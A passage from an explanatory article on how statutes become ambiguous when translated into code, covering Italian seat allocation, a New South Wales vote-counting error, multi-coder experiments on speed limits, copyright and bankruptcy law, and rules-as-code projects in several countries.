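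The other mismatch began in Puglia, where the Greens and Left Alliance had won one seat and two colleges had almost equal claims to it. The program and the officials assigned the seat to different colleges. The party's leading candidate, Aboubakar Soumahoro, headed its lists in four colleges, so the choice also affected which seat Soumahoro took and who filled the others. As a result, the program's list of winners included Giovanni Paglia, while the official list had Elisabetta Piccolotti instead.

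The Committee on Elections opened investigations into both cases in July 2025. The first case comes from inconsistent arithmetic, and the second from a margin too small for the vote counts to settle. Neither involves the exclusion in step 6.

### Who would have won a seat

Coppola then changed only the reading and the order of the constituencies, starting from the order in the official worksheets. Reversing that order under reading A replaced 6 deputies with 6 others and moved one more to a different college.

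There are about 10²⁸ possible orders, so Coppola ran a random sample of 1,000. They produced 560 different sets of results, and only 74 of the orders elected exactly the same people as C. In a larger sample of 15 million orders, the seats of 140 people depended on the order. Roberto Rampi of the Democratic Party didn't get a seat under C but got a seat in 707 of the first 1,000 orders.

These figures show how much freedom reading A leaves. They are not probabilities of what would happen in a real count, because an office would probably work down some conventional list. They may also understate the freedom that the statute as a whole allows, because the article on colleges has a similar exclusion clause and Coppola kept to one reading of it throughout.

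With the constituencies in the worksheets' order, four deputies won seats under A but not C, and four others won seats under C but not A, including Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party.

The difference arose near the end of the list. By the time reading A reached the leftover seats in Sardinia, the Five Star Movement had 43 seats, although it was entitled to 41. (The exclusion doesn't limit whole-number seats, so these can take a party past its total.) The centre-right took one of the two leftover seats. Five Star had the next largest decimal part, 0.6781, but step 6 excluded it and a smaller party, so the other seat went to the centre-left, whose decimal part was 0.0062.

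That seat brought the centre-left up to its national total, so step 6 excluded it in the last constituency, Trentino-Alto Adige, despite its decimal part of 0.8562. The centre-right won a seat there with a decimal part of 0.0124. Step 5 is supposed to reward large decimal parts, but the order of the list nearly reversed that here.

Reading B left two seats that no rule in the text could assign, one in the Sicilia 2 constituency and one in Sardinia. In each, the centre-right took the first leftover seat, which used up its only decimal part there. Every other party with a claim to the second seat had already reached its national total. The centre-right finished two seats short, and the repair couldn't help because no party had a surplus to give up.

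Reading A can leave seats empty in the same way, though it didn't do so in the worksheets' order or its reverse. The table compares the readings across random orders:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result depends on the order | yes | yes | no |
| Orders that leave seats empty | 29% | 46% | none |
| Orders that give the official party totals | 62% | 16% | all |

The figures for A and B come from the same 1,000 orders. For C, Coppola proved that the order makes no difference as long as no tie affects the result, and he found no such ties in 2022.

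Coppola's vote counts differed slightly from the final certified ones, so he also tested whether small errors could explain the gap between A and C. He altered every party's vote slightly and reran both readings. All eight differences remained in every run when the errors were as large as the observed 0.06 percent, and in 47 of 100 runs when the errors were five times as large.

### The lawyer's reply

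Coppola distinguishes two standards, anticipating that a lawyer could object to running an election by just any procedure the wording allows. A procedure is *algorithmically admissible* if it performs exactly the operations in the text, in an order consistent with the text, and adds choices only where the text leaves them open. It is *legally admissible* if it is also acceptable under the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, which consider more than the wording of one provision. He claims only that A, B and C are algorithmically admissible, and accepts that a full legal analysis might leave only C.

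Several arguments favour C. The law contains a long repair procedure that would be nearly pointless under B, though this argument is weaker against A, which also produced surpluses on the 2022 votes. A constitutional argument applies against both A and B. The Chamber has a fixed number of members and citizens have an equal vote, so a court would be reluctant to accept a reading that leaves seats empty or lets an arbitrary list decide who wins them. Official practice and the parliamentary documentation on what the 2017 reform intended also favour C.

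These arguments are fairly convincing, and they make it hard to say that step 6 put the wrong people in the Chamber. But a citizen who has only the statute can't tell which calculation the office will perform, and the handbook that would settle the matter is not public. Crafa found no legal source establishing whether the other two readings have the same legal force as C, and puts that question to legal scholars.

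The reply also doesn't cover the second ambiguity about order, which is in the repair procedure. Crafa found no document that shows which transfers come first, so practice doesn't help in choosing between the readings. Coppola's program never had to move a seat between constituencies at this stage in 2022, so the order of transfers made no difference that year.

Step 6 would be easy to redraft. Crafa proposes that the office first hand out the whole-number seats, then distribute the leftovers only among parties still below their national totals. She would also like statutes to set out such procedures as numbered steps or pseudocode, which lawyers can read and dispute more easily than software. The electoral law already used more than prose to specify the ballot paper, attaching a picture to its description of the layout as rectangles inside larger rectangles.

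Italy has had a new electoral law since 24 October 2026, according to Zazoom's *In vigore la nuova legge elettorale* (2026). It abolishes the single-member districts and adds a bonus of seats tied to 42 percent of the vote, as NT+ Diritto's *Riforma legge elettorale* reported when the Senate approved it. The Chamber's proportional seats still have to be distributed among constituencies and colleges, so shuffling the constituencies would be a useful test of the new law too.

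### A council seat in New South Wales

Officials in Italy seem to have applied one reading consistently. But in Griffith, a town in New South Wales, Australia, an undefined term in the counting rules probably led a candidate to lose a council seat in 2012. Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) traced the case in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*.

Voters there rank the candidates. With *v* votes and *s* seats, a candidate needs a quota of ⌊*v*/(*s* + 1)⌋ + 1 votes to win, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a winner has more than the quota, the surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's votes pass to the voters' next choices.

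New South Wales picks a winner's surplus votes by random sampling. The legislation seems meant to limit the sample to ballots the winner received in the "last transfer", but it doesn't define the term, so it is unclear, for instance, whether votes from several candidates elected at the same time count as one transfer or several.

In Griffith, Paul Rossetto received 79, 0 and 4 votes from the surpluses of three elected candidates. Then Brian Hopper dropped out, and 99 of Hopper's votes took Rossetto over the quota. According to the prose in the electoral commission's software specification, only votes from transfers that brought a candidate to the quota should count, which gives 99. The pseudocode below it also included the three earlier transfers, which gives 182, and the software did the same.

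With only 99 ballots, fewer votes could have passed to another candidate, because many of the 99 had no further preference. Most of the votes that did pass went to Alison Balind, who narrowly beat Rina Mercuri for a seat. Because of the random sampling, Conway and colleagues could only estimate each candidate's chances. They estimated that Mercuri had about a 10 percent chance of winning a seat under the official count and a 91 percent chance if only the 99 ballots were available.

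It would be hard to justify 182 under the legislation. Rossetto crossed the quota because one candidate dropped out, so the uncertainty about several candidates elected together didn't arise. This was mainly a mistake in the specification, but the missing definition made it possible. The specification had to supply its own definition, and it included two that contradicted each other. The software used in 2008 had handled a similar case in the narrower way.

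Nobody noticed the contradiction during certification. An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification. Conway and colleagues found it by writing their own program from the specification and spending days trying to reconcile the results. The commission then corrected its software. The researchers were still not certain their own count was right, because the legislation and the specification were so unclear.

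They also describe a defect in the law of the Australian Capital Territory. When three candidates tied for last place, officials had to go back to the most recent count at which all three had different totals. There might be no such count, even going back to the start, when everyone had zero. The territory's electoral commission knew about this, and its software looked instead for a count at which one of the three was behind the other two. Researchers at the Australian National University showed that the choice between these methods could change the result.

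New South Wales had almost the same problem with three-way ties. Conway and colleagues used one reasonable interpretation in their program, and the commission used a different one in its own. The commission later told them informally which interpretation it had chosen. Even under that interpretation, they found three three-way ties in the 2016 local elections where the official count had excluded the wrong candidate, though this probably didn't change who won.

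## Experiments in which several people coded the same law

Conway and colleagues found the New South Wales mistake by writing a second program, but one such discovery doesn't show how often independent translators disagree, or how often unclear wording is the reason. Researchers have tested this more directly by having several people code the same rule and comparing what they wrote.

### Fifty-two programs for one commute

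Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested whether a speed limit is as easy to code as it looks. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programmers were 52 computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each received the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded during an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. The students had two weeks to write software that issued tickets, and they worked without consulting each other.

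The researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

Some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour on a route with at most two police cars. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that programs by students who had followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. The researchers expected programs to keep varying widely unless lawmakers or the police took precautions, such as writing a specification and testing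 the software rigorously.

A short invented example shows how the numbers can differ so much. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and a car's computer records these speeds, one per second: 54, 56, 57, 56, 55, 56, 62, 63, 56, 54. The number of tickets depends on how the programmer groups the readings and how much speeding the program tolerates:

| Tolerance | One ticket per reading | One ticket per unbroken stretch |
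|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| 5 mph | 2 | 1 |
| 10 mph | 0 | 0 |

A programmer could also decide that one second at 55 doesn't end an offence, which would reduce the two tickets in the top row to one.

Only part of this variation comes from unclear law. A speed limit doesn't specify where one offence ends and the next begins. Police officers rarely have to decide this, because they measure a car's speed once and then stop the car. A lawyer could defend either one ticket or two for these ten seconds. Seven tickets would be much harder to defend, because taking readings twice as often would roughly double the number of offences.

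A car doing 56 mph is over a 55 mph limit however one reads the rule, so the tolerance doesn't come from ambiguity in the law. A programmer who ignores the extra 1 mph is copying the police, who usually allow 5 to 10 mph. There are good reasons to allow some margin. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. Sensors also make errors, so a reading of 56 may not prove that the car was going faster than 55, but that uncertainty is about the evidence rather than the meaning of the limit.

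### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues compared how three legally trained research assistants coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The assistants, who had already worked together on a coding project, used Turnip, a language that combines rules and exceptions with markers for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A coder first defines *atoms*, which are mostly named yes-or-no statements such as "the work is a computer program", and then combines them into rules.

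In the first week, the coders worked without contacting each other and coded four exceptions to copyright, including those for research or study and for reporting the news. In the second week, they coded three other sections after a two-hour meeting to agree on the main atoms.

Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two coders' work by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number they had written. If one coder wrote 60 atoms, another wrote 40 and they had 10 in common, the similarity would be 10/50, or 20 percent. They measured rules the same way. The averages for the three pairs were as follows:

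| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms after cleaning | 40% | 85% |
| Rules as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules after cleaning | 17% | 39% |

"Cleaning" mostly meant standardising names and tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that wouldn't run. It raised the similarity of the first week's atoms from 4 to 40 percent, so much of the apparent disagreement was about naming.

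This measure is useful when several coders divide up a long statute, because their work has to fit together. It is a poor guide to ambiguity because it compares the text of the programs, not their results. For example, one coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another can write it as two, and the programs will always give the same results. Similarly, one coder used a single atom for "research or study" where another used eight more detailed ones.

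To reconcile those two versions, Witt and colleagues suggest a rule under which any of the eight atoms establishes a purpose of research or study. But the atoms' names describe why somebody *produced* a work, for instance to teach a course, while the exception depends on why somebody *copies* it. Read literally, the rule would treat a publisher who copied a lecturer's course notes to sell them as acting for research or study, though the copying would still have to be fair. The rule makes the programs look more alike, but testing it on the publisher's case would expose the mistake.

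Another difference that looks stylistic could affect results. The Act gives copyright owners control over some commercial rentals of sound recordings, but not when the work is a computer program. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule, and another wrote a general rule with an exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both versions sound. Under the logic they describe, however, a condition holds only once it has been established. If nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program, the version with the condition produces no result, while the version with the exception gives the owner the right. Sergot and colleagues had a similar problem with missing information about an abandoned infant's parents.

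Some differences were plain mistakes. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard in judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote them as ordinary statements, so the program's output would be that the decision-maker had considered the matters, when the section requires the decision-maker to consider them.

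In the published extracts, only one of the three coders included how substantial the copied part is. Unless the other two covered this elsewhere, a majority vote among the programs would have dropped a matter the Act lists.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a later experiment in which eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, tried a stricter protocol on the Australian Act. Under this protocol, coders build each atom from a fixed pattern, such as subject, verb and object, so "copyright subsists in the work" becomes `Copyright_Subsist_Work`. They then identify obligations and permissions, set out the conditions and results, and write the code.

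The groups' atoms were 89 percent similar and their rules 87 percent similar when the research team monitored their coding. On other sections, which the groups coded without monitoring, similarity fell to 47 percent for atoms and 18 percent for rules. When the researchers also matched atoms and rules that had the same meaning but different wording, these figures rose to 58 and 38 percent.

The protocol probably helped, since even the unmonitored rules were more alike than those from the first week of the earlier experiment. But the highest scores may partly reflect the researchers' guidance. The low scores don't show that the Act is unclear, because some students overlooked conditions or misunderstood a section, and none were native speakers of English. A naming protocol could still make ambiguity easier to find, because once coders name things the same way, the remaining differences are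 more likely to concern the law.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software that advises people about their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts for fraud, child support and alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

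Courts agree that each kind of debt must be considered separately. Escher and colleagues tested the tools on invented debtors with different combinations of debts, and only two tools gave correct and complete advice, one from each type of team. Some teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their tools never asked those users about student loans. Several thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right" but added that it "seems like what it's saying."

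"Undue hardship" is vague, and courts use two tests for it. Most federal appeals courts follow the Brunner test, which requires debtors to show that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two appeals courts instead weigh all the circumstances, a more lenient test.

None of the nine teams without a law student recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it in a question and left the user to decide what it meant, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception. Three of the nine had come across the Brunner test online but didn't discuss or use it.

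It is sometimes reasonable to repeat a vague phrase. Sergot and colleagues also left "good character" for the user to judge, but they knew what they were leaving open. These teams didn't realise that their question was difficult, and they asked people with no legal training to answer it even though the courts differ on it.

All six teams with a law student recognised the ambiguity. Five made the courts' tests stricter so the tests would be easier to code. For example, many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

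The law students were less successful at getting their knowledge into the code. They drew flowcharts or wrote outlines for their partners, but these often didn't specify what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt, so the computer scientist had to guess. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the result. By contrast, the French law students who had certified faulty Catala code had read it. Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists but none of the six law students were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide cases.

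Only one team of computer scientists produced a correct tool. One partner on that team first thought that the three kinds of debt depended on each other, until the other looked up the section online and changed the first partner's mind. Pairs that divided the legal research had no such arguments, because each partner accepted whatever the other reported. So people who code a law independently need to cover the same provisions for their disagreements to reveal anything.

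The participants were students who had a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their software over many years. Still, the experiment shows how easily people can settle a legal question without realising there is one.

### Finding out why two programs differ

To tell whether a disagreement comes from the law, researchers first have to run both programs on the same facts. Programs that differ only in style will give the same results on every set of facts. If the coders used different atomic propositions, someone has to write a common list of facts and map each program's inputs to it. This mapping is another translation and can introduce its own errors.

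If they do give different results, a lawyer should look at the simplest distinguishing case, without knowing which program gave which result, and judge whether the wording supports both. The differences in these experiments would probably come out as follows:

| What the coders did differently | Distinguishing case | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Counted a brief slowdown as the end of an offence, or ignored it | A car that slows to 55 for one second and speeds up again | Ambiguity |
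| Allowed 5 mph over the limit, or nothing | A car doing 56 in a 55 zone | Enforcement practice |
| Wrote "A or B" as one rule, or as two | None | Style |
| Coded "shall" as a statement, or as an obligation | An official who ignored one of the five matters | Mistake |
| Stopped after the question about child support, or went on | Someone who owes child support and has a student loan | Mistake |
| Used the Brunner test, or weighed all the circumstances | A debtor in lasting poverty who never tried to repay | Ambiguity |

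Asking several lawyers separately would be better, since people overestimate how many others share their reading. Even then, their answer may not be final. Witt and colleagues point out that Australian courts can rule only on actual disputes, so a coder can't ask a court in advance which reading is correct. Judges in most parts of the United States have to follow one of the two hardship tests, so a program could choose between them based on where the debtor lives.

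Agreement between programs is harder to interpret, because coders may happen to choose the same reading of an ambiguous sentence. Suppose a sentence has two readings and each coder independently has a 10 percent chance of choosing the less obvious one. Two coders will choose differently only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). With ten coders, the chance that at least two disagree rises to about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰).

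Adding coders doesn't help reveal an ambiguity if they all share the same assumption. The six tools that repeated "undue hardship" would produce the same result for every student loan if users gave them the same answers, and a seventh computer scientist would probably have repeated the phrase too. A law student would have been more useful, because all six law students recognised the problem.

Cases that courts have already decided are another useful check, because the answers don't depend on the coders' assumptions. Witt and colleagues recommend turning such cases into tests, though they tried only a few. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader move among researchers away from translating statutes literally. A coder who worked only from the words "undue hardship" could not have known that the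 courts use two legal tests.

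## Official rules-as-code projects and the case for leaving law vague

The law students who recognised the trouble with "undue hardship" couldn't reword the Bankruptcy Code, and Merigoux and colleagues couldn't get the French ministries to settle the shared-bedroom case. Rules as code is a proposal to do the coding earlier, while the rule is still a draft. A programmer who finds two readings of a sentence can ask the person who wrote it, who can change it.

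The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, made the case for rules as code in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper by Mohun and Roberts. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, quotes their claim that rules as code "envisions a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself". Under the definition they adopt, officials draft legislation, regulations and policies in languages that computers can read and use. People often use the term for more modest work too, such as an agency coding an existing Act for its website.

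### New Zealand's Better Rules

New Zealand led the early rules-as-code movement, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation, which funds legal research. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) describes a three-week trial that began in late January of that year. The team wanted to fix a process in which policy analysts pass their decisions to legislative drafters, whose text goes to business analysts and then to programmers. Each group has to translate a document it had no part in writing.

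The trial brought these people together in a core team of nine, which included two legislative drafters, a policy analyst, a service designer, three specialists who turn tax law into rules for staff to apply, and a programmer on loan from a private company. They chose two Acts that were already causing problems. The Rates Rebate Act of 1973 refunds up to $620 a year of council property tax to people on low incomes, and the Holidays Act of 2003 guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave.

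For each Act, the team worked from diagrams towards text and code:

1. A *concept model* shows the things the Act deals with, such as ratepayers, rates and applications, and how they relate.
2. A *decision model* lists the questions that somebody has to answer and the facts needed for each, without putting the questions in order.
3. For the rebate, a *flow model* then set the order.
4. The team used the models to write new legislative text, structured English known as pseudocode, and software.

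OECD's *Better Rules, Better Outcomes*, a case study of the trial, adds that the team drew decision trees and wrote the code in Python.

The clearest ambiguity was in the word "week", which the Holidays Act uses as if everyone worked from Monday to Friday. Suppose Mia works two days one week and four the next. If leave is measured against the week in which she takes it, a day off uses half a week of leave in a short week and a quarter in a long one. Her four weeks of leave then come to 8 days if she takes them all in short weeks and 16 if she takes them all in long ones. If her employer goes by her average of three days a week, she gets 12 days whenever she takes them. When the answer isn't obvious, employers and employees have to agree on one, which the team considered unrealistic, and a payroll program needs an answer before they have agreed.

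The Rates Rebate Act has a different defect. It merges the eligibility test with the calculation of the rebate, so every ratepayer is eligible but most are entitled to nothing. This isn't an ambiguity, because every reader would reach the same result, but people can't tell whether to apply without doing the whole calculation. A later amendment also treats retirement village residents as ratepayers, although they deal with different people and supply different information.

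Based on this, the team recommended that drafters keep obligations out of definitions and avoid nesting one definition inside another. It also recommended putting the narrowest condition first, and putting conditions without a yes-or-no answer as late as possible so that they don't cast doubt on the certain ones.

### Three versions of one formula

The team reported that writing the text, pseudocode and software together had kept them aligned and eliminated translation errors. Their published examples suggest otherwise. For the demonstration they simplified the rebate formula, and the draft legislation gives it as:

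subsidy = income - base-rate / number of dependants x 10% x payment made

The base rate is $15,000, and the payment is the year's rates. Take a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and rates of $2,000:

| Version | Grouping | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with the usual order of arithmetic | 25,000 − (15,000 ÷ 2 × 10% × 2,000) | −$1,475,000 |
| Text, worked from left to right | (25,000 − 15,000) ÷ 2 × 10% × 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
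| Python | (25,000 − 15,000) ÷ (2 × 10% × 2,000) | $25 |

The amounts are meaningless because nobody intended to use this formula, but the text and the code should have matched. The programmer had to choose where to put the brackets, and nobody added them to the text afterwards.

The text also has a gap, because its calculation divides by zero for a household without dependants. The programmer noticed this and made the code replace zero with one, adding a comment about not dividing by 0. The draft still has the gap, although two legislative drafters were on the team.

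The draft text of the eligibility rule makes a person eligible "if" three conditions hold, while the pseudocode uses "only if". Allen thought this was the difference drafters most often overlook. As printed, the code for retirement villages sets "has a residential unit" to false just before checking it, so no resident could qualify.

It would be unfair to expect polished work from a three-week trial with one programmer. A single test case would have exposed most of these mistakes, but the team listed testing draft rules on scenarios among the ideas it had no time to try. A later New Zealand Government blog post, *What is Better Rules*, describes the method as writing plain language, rule statements and code, and repeating as necessary. In these examples, the programmer found the problems but solved them only in the code. Having a drafter in the room isn't enough unless somebody also makes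 sure the prose reflects each programming decision.

### What New Zealand did next

The lab behind the trial also built a rebate calculator and a tool that tells new parents which of about 18 benefits they might get. For many of these benefits, the lab traced 80 to 90 percent of the rules to legislation. It found the rest on agency websites and inferred that they came from the agencies' own policies. "Income" included child support for some benefits but not for others. One ministry defined being single in terms of financial, emotional and physical support, which left it unclear whether someone who was dating still counted as single.

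In March 2019, a larger group began working half-days for six weeks on accident compensation law. Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration* (2019) describes the aim as a blueprint of the entitlement rules that could support a rewrite of the Act. According to the OECD, the ministry responsible for the Holidays Act also used lessons from the first trial in its review of that Act.

All this work started from laws already in force. The closest case to the original proposal is a New Zealand method for paying business tax in instalments, which Inland Revenue developed over 18 months with accounting-software companies. Inland Revenue showed the companies draft legislation early and let them object. The New Zealand Government says this led to supportive submissions and workable software, but gives no example of a clause that changed because code had exposed a second interpretation.

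### Singapore's data-breach duty in L4

Researchers at Singapore Management University designed L4, a domain-specific language for laws and contracts, to avoid the ambiguities of ordinary language while staying close to the structure of a legal text. One of their examples encodes the duty to report data breaches under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act. The L4 documentation's *Data Breach Notification Example* describes this encoding as a guide to help laypeople find out whether a breach has occurred, what they have to do and how soon.

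The code has two phases. In the first, the organisation assesses the breach and decides whether the law requires a report. The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, can demand an explanation if the organisation does nothing. In the second phase, the organisation notifies the Commission and has three days to notify the people affected. If it is late, it must still notify them and also explain the delay to the Commission.

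The Commission can forbid the organisation to tell those people. If the program contained only the two rules, with no priority between them, an organisation under such a ban would have to both notify people and keep quiet. The encoding gives the ban its own branch, which comes before the duty to notify individuals in the code. Timing also matters, because a ban is useless once the emails have gone out. Any encoding of the duty has to track whether the organisation has already notified people, may still do so, or can't.

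The L4 documentation doesn't report any defect in the Act, but the documentation was written to explain the code, so this is weak evidence that the Act is clear. The example is also incomplete, because its authors disabled the code for the Act's schedule, which lists kinds of personal data, such as data that identifies children or shows someone's net worth.

They do document a defect in some invented speed limits. Lim, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, give cars a limit of 90 km/h on workdays and 130 km/h on highways, and sports cars a limit of 320 km/h on highways. Drafters rank such rules with "subject to" and "despite", and L4 has a keyword for each:

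- The highway rule applies despite the workday rule.
- The sports-car rule applies despite the highway rule.
- The sports-car rule is subject to the workday rule.

Each line makes sense by itself, but for a sports car on a highway on a workday, every rule gives way to another. L4 rewrites each "despite" as a "subject to" in the other rule, then tries to arrange the rules so that none depends on itself. This is impossible here, so L4 rejects the set.

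Lim and colleagues broke the circle by making the highway rule subject to the workday rule. This also lowers the workday highway limit for an ordinary car from 130 to 90. Software can find such a circle before a bill passes, but the legislature has to choose how to break it, because there are several ways to do so and they produce different laws.

### The Netherlands and Germany in late 2026

The Dutch project RegelRecht starts from the software that agencies already use. In December 2026, Anne Schuth and Eelco Hotting of the Dutch Digital Service argued that governments publish statutes but not the rules their software runs. They propose that an agency publish its interpretation of a statute, article by article, in a form that lawyers can read and computers can execute. The agency would then use this specification to decide cases, and anyone who received a decision could run the specification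 again.

Colpaert (2026), in *About rule languages and interoperability*, sees this mainly as a change in how an administration works, because nobody currently approves the version of the rule that runs. Under the proposal, somebody would have to take responsibility for the interpretation. Lawyers and programmers would review the same document and treat any change to it like a change to a published policy.

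So far RegelRecht has working software and a demonstration in which users can change a threshold and see who would lose an allowance. Jos De Roo, a colleague of Colpaert's, loaded the published rules into a separate program and tested it on the project's own cases without reading the project's code. This suggests that outsiders can use the format. But the test checks only the software, not whether the project interpreted the law correctly, because both programs rely on the same specification and every choice in it.

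The repository on code.overheid.nl, the Dutch government's site for public code, was active in early December 2026 and contained several proofs of concept. Nothing in the repository or in Colpaert's account shows an agency using the project to decide real cases.

Germany plans to begin a three-year trial called Law as Code in early 2027. Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that federal, state and local governments will take part, with a shared workspace for modelling rules, a coordination office and staff training. One possible method, Rulemapping, turns legal provisions into visual decision trees. People will still decide cases that involve discretion. The federal digital ministry was looking for a software supplier in June 2026, according to its tender notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software* (2026).

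The trial builds on a pilot in the state of Thuringia, which has used coded rules and AI on building permits since October 2025. The ministry says the pilot has successfully checked several dozen applications. Hesse gives no error rate, and the pilot is meant to speed up permits, so we can learn little from it about whether coding exposed anything unclear in building law.

SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, describes the goal on its *Law as Code* page as a "state-authorised" model of the law that courts, agencies, companies and citizens can all use. According to IT-Planungsrat's *Sonderauftrag Law as Code* (2026), a single reference would replace the separate versions that agencies now write. That should end much duplicated work and accidental inconsistency. But it would also leave no independent program to compare with the reference, unless two teams code each law separately before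 Germany adopts one version.

### What the vague words are for

These projects could make law clearer than it ought to be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who made the term "open texture" familiar to lawyers in *The Concept of Law* (1961), used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but lawmakers may never have considered a child's electric toy car, and so may not have decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's fun. Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts or know in advance what they would want in each, so if they permanently fix the meaning of "vehicle", they decide the unforeseen cases blindly.

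Legislators may also leave a word vague because they disagree. Suppose half of them want to excuse anyone who misses a deadline while caring for a relative, and the other half don't. Both sides can vote for "reasonable excuse" and leave the question to the courts. If a programmer asks them for a list of valid excuses, the bill may fail, but if nobody asks, the programmer may end up writing the list.

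Hildebrandt objects in *Code-driven Law* that code freezes the future by applying an interpretation from the day of coding to much later events. COHUBICOL, which Hildebrandt led, regards people's ability to dispute the meaning of a sentence as a protection against whoever applies the law to them. It wants the law to keep meanings stable while still allowing them to change. Laurence Diver similarly argues that software tends to demand compliance with one fixed rule and leaves the person subject to it no room to argue about what the rule means.

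Translating statutes into code also shifts power from courts to programmers. A court interprets a statute after a dispute has arisen, hears both sides and gives reasons, while a programmer interprets it in advance for everyone, usually without hearing from anyone. *Comments on OECD Rules as Code*, a reply to the OECD paper, argues that interpretation is part of making law and cites an English judge who called the courts "finishers, refiners and polishers of legislation". The New Zealand Law Foundation warns that enacting statutes as code would weaken the judiciary and give the executive too much power.

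How serious this objection is depends on what the code does. McBride and Diver's *Research Study on Computational Law* describes a spectrum of effects that begins with machine-readable labels on documents and software for drafters. Hildebrandt reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal effect. A model used to test a bill and then discarded has no legal effect. RegelRecht as proposed would decide cases, so the objection applies to it much more strongly.

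Agencies, however, already decide millions of cases with code that interprets the law, and outsiders can't read most of it. RegelRecht's specification looks rigid next to a judge's careful reading, but it looks like an improvement on CRISTAL, the French benefits system written in COBOL, because a claimant could at least find the interpretation and dispute it. Lokin (2026), in *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, notes that automation can also help with legal certainty and equal treatment, even as it threatens the openness that lets officials weigh interests in an individual case.

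### Four replies tested on "reasonable"

People who favour rules as code have several replies to these objections. An invented addition to the rebate rules is a convenient test:

> A ratepayer must apply by 30 June. The council must accept a later application if the ratepayer had a reasonable excuse and applied within 20 working days after it ended.

Rosa spent May, June and July caring for her dying father. He died on 31 July, and she applied on 10 August.

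The New Zealand team recommended coding rules that involve calculations, factual tests or repeated procedures. The two time limits qualify, but "reasonable excuse" doesn't. If the council codes the 30 June deadline without the exception, its website will immediately reject Rosa's application, and nobody who applies online will be able to rely on a reasonable excuse. To avoid this, the council has to send every late application to a person, even though most of the provision can be coded.

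The program can leave judgment to people by asking whether the ratepayer had a reasonable excuse, and then calculate the rest. This preserves Hart's open texture and the legislators' compromise, since nobody has to list the excuses in advance. L4 can generate such questions automatically. *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that turns the facts its rules need into interview questions and passes the answers to a reasoning program.

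An official should answer the question, because Rosa may not know what the courts count as reasonable. The program also needs a third answer, "not yet decided". If it treats an unproved excuse as no excuse, as a Prolog program would, it refuses Rosa before anyone has considered her reasons.

Coding the provision this way also exposes an ambiguity separate from the vague term, because the program needs the date on which the excuse ended. If Rosa had applied on 30 August, it could matter whether her excuse ended on the day her father died or on the day of the funeral a week later. A drafter could resolve this ambiguity and still leave "reasonable" vague.

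Suppose the council's program accepts only the ratepayer's own illness as an excuse. If the council publishes the program and clearly labels it as one interpretation of the law, Rosa can see why it refused her and what she has to argue against. Running the program again would only produce the same refusal, so she needs a person who can overrule it, and the council needs to tell her about that person in its refusal letter. With at most $620 at stake, she is unlikely to go to court, so the council's reading may remain the rule in practice for years.

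*The prose should stay authoritative.* If Rosa does sue, the court can hold that caring for a dying parent is a reasonable excuse, and the council must then change its program. This would be harder if people could rely equally on the code and the prose, as the New Zealand team proposed, because the court would have two official texts, one of which plainly excluded her. Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*, from the researchers behind the New Zealand Law Foundation's warning, supports computational models of statutes as long as the models never become legislation. It also calls for Parliament to give more guidance on how to judge the "reasonable reliability" of automated systems, which also requires human judgment.

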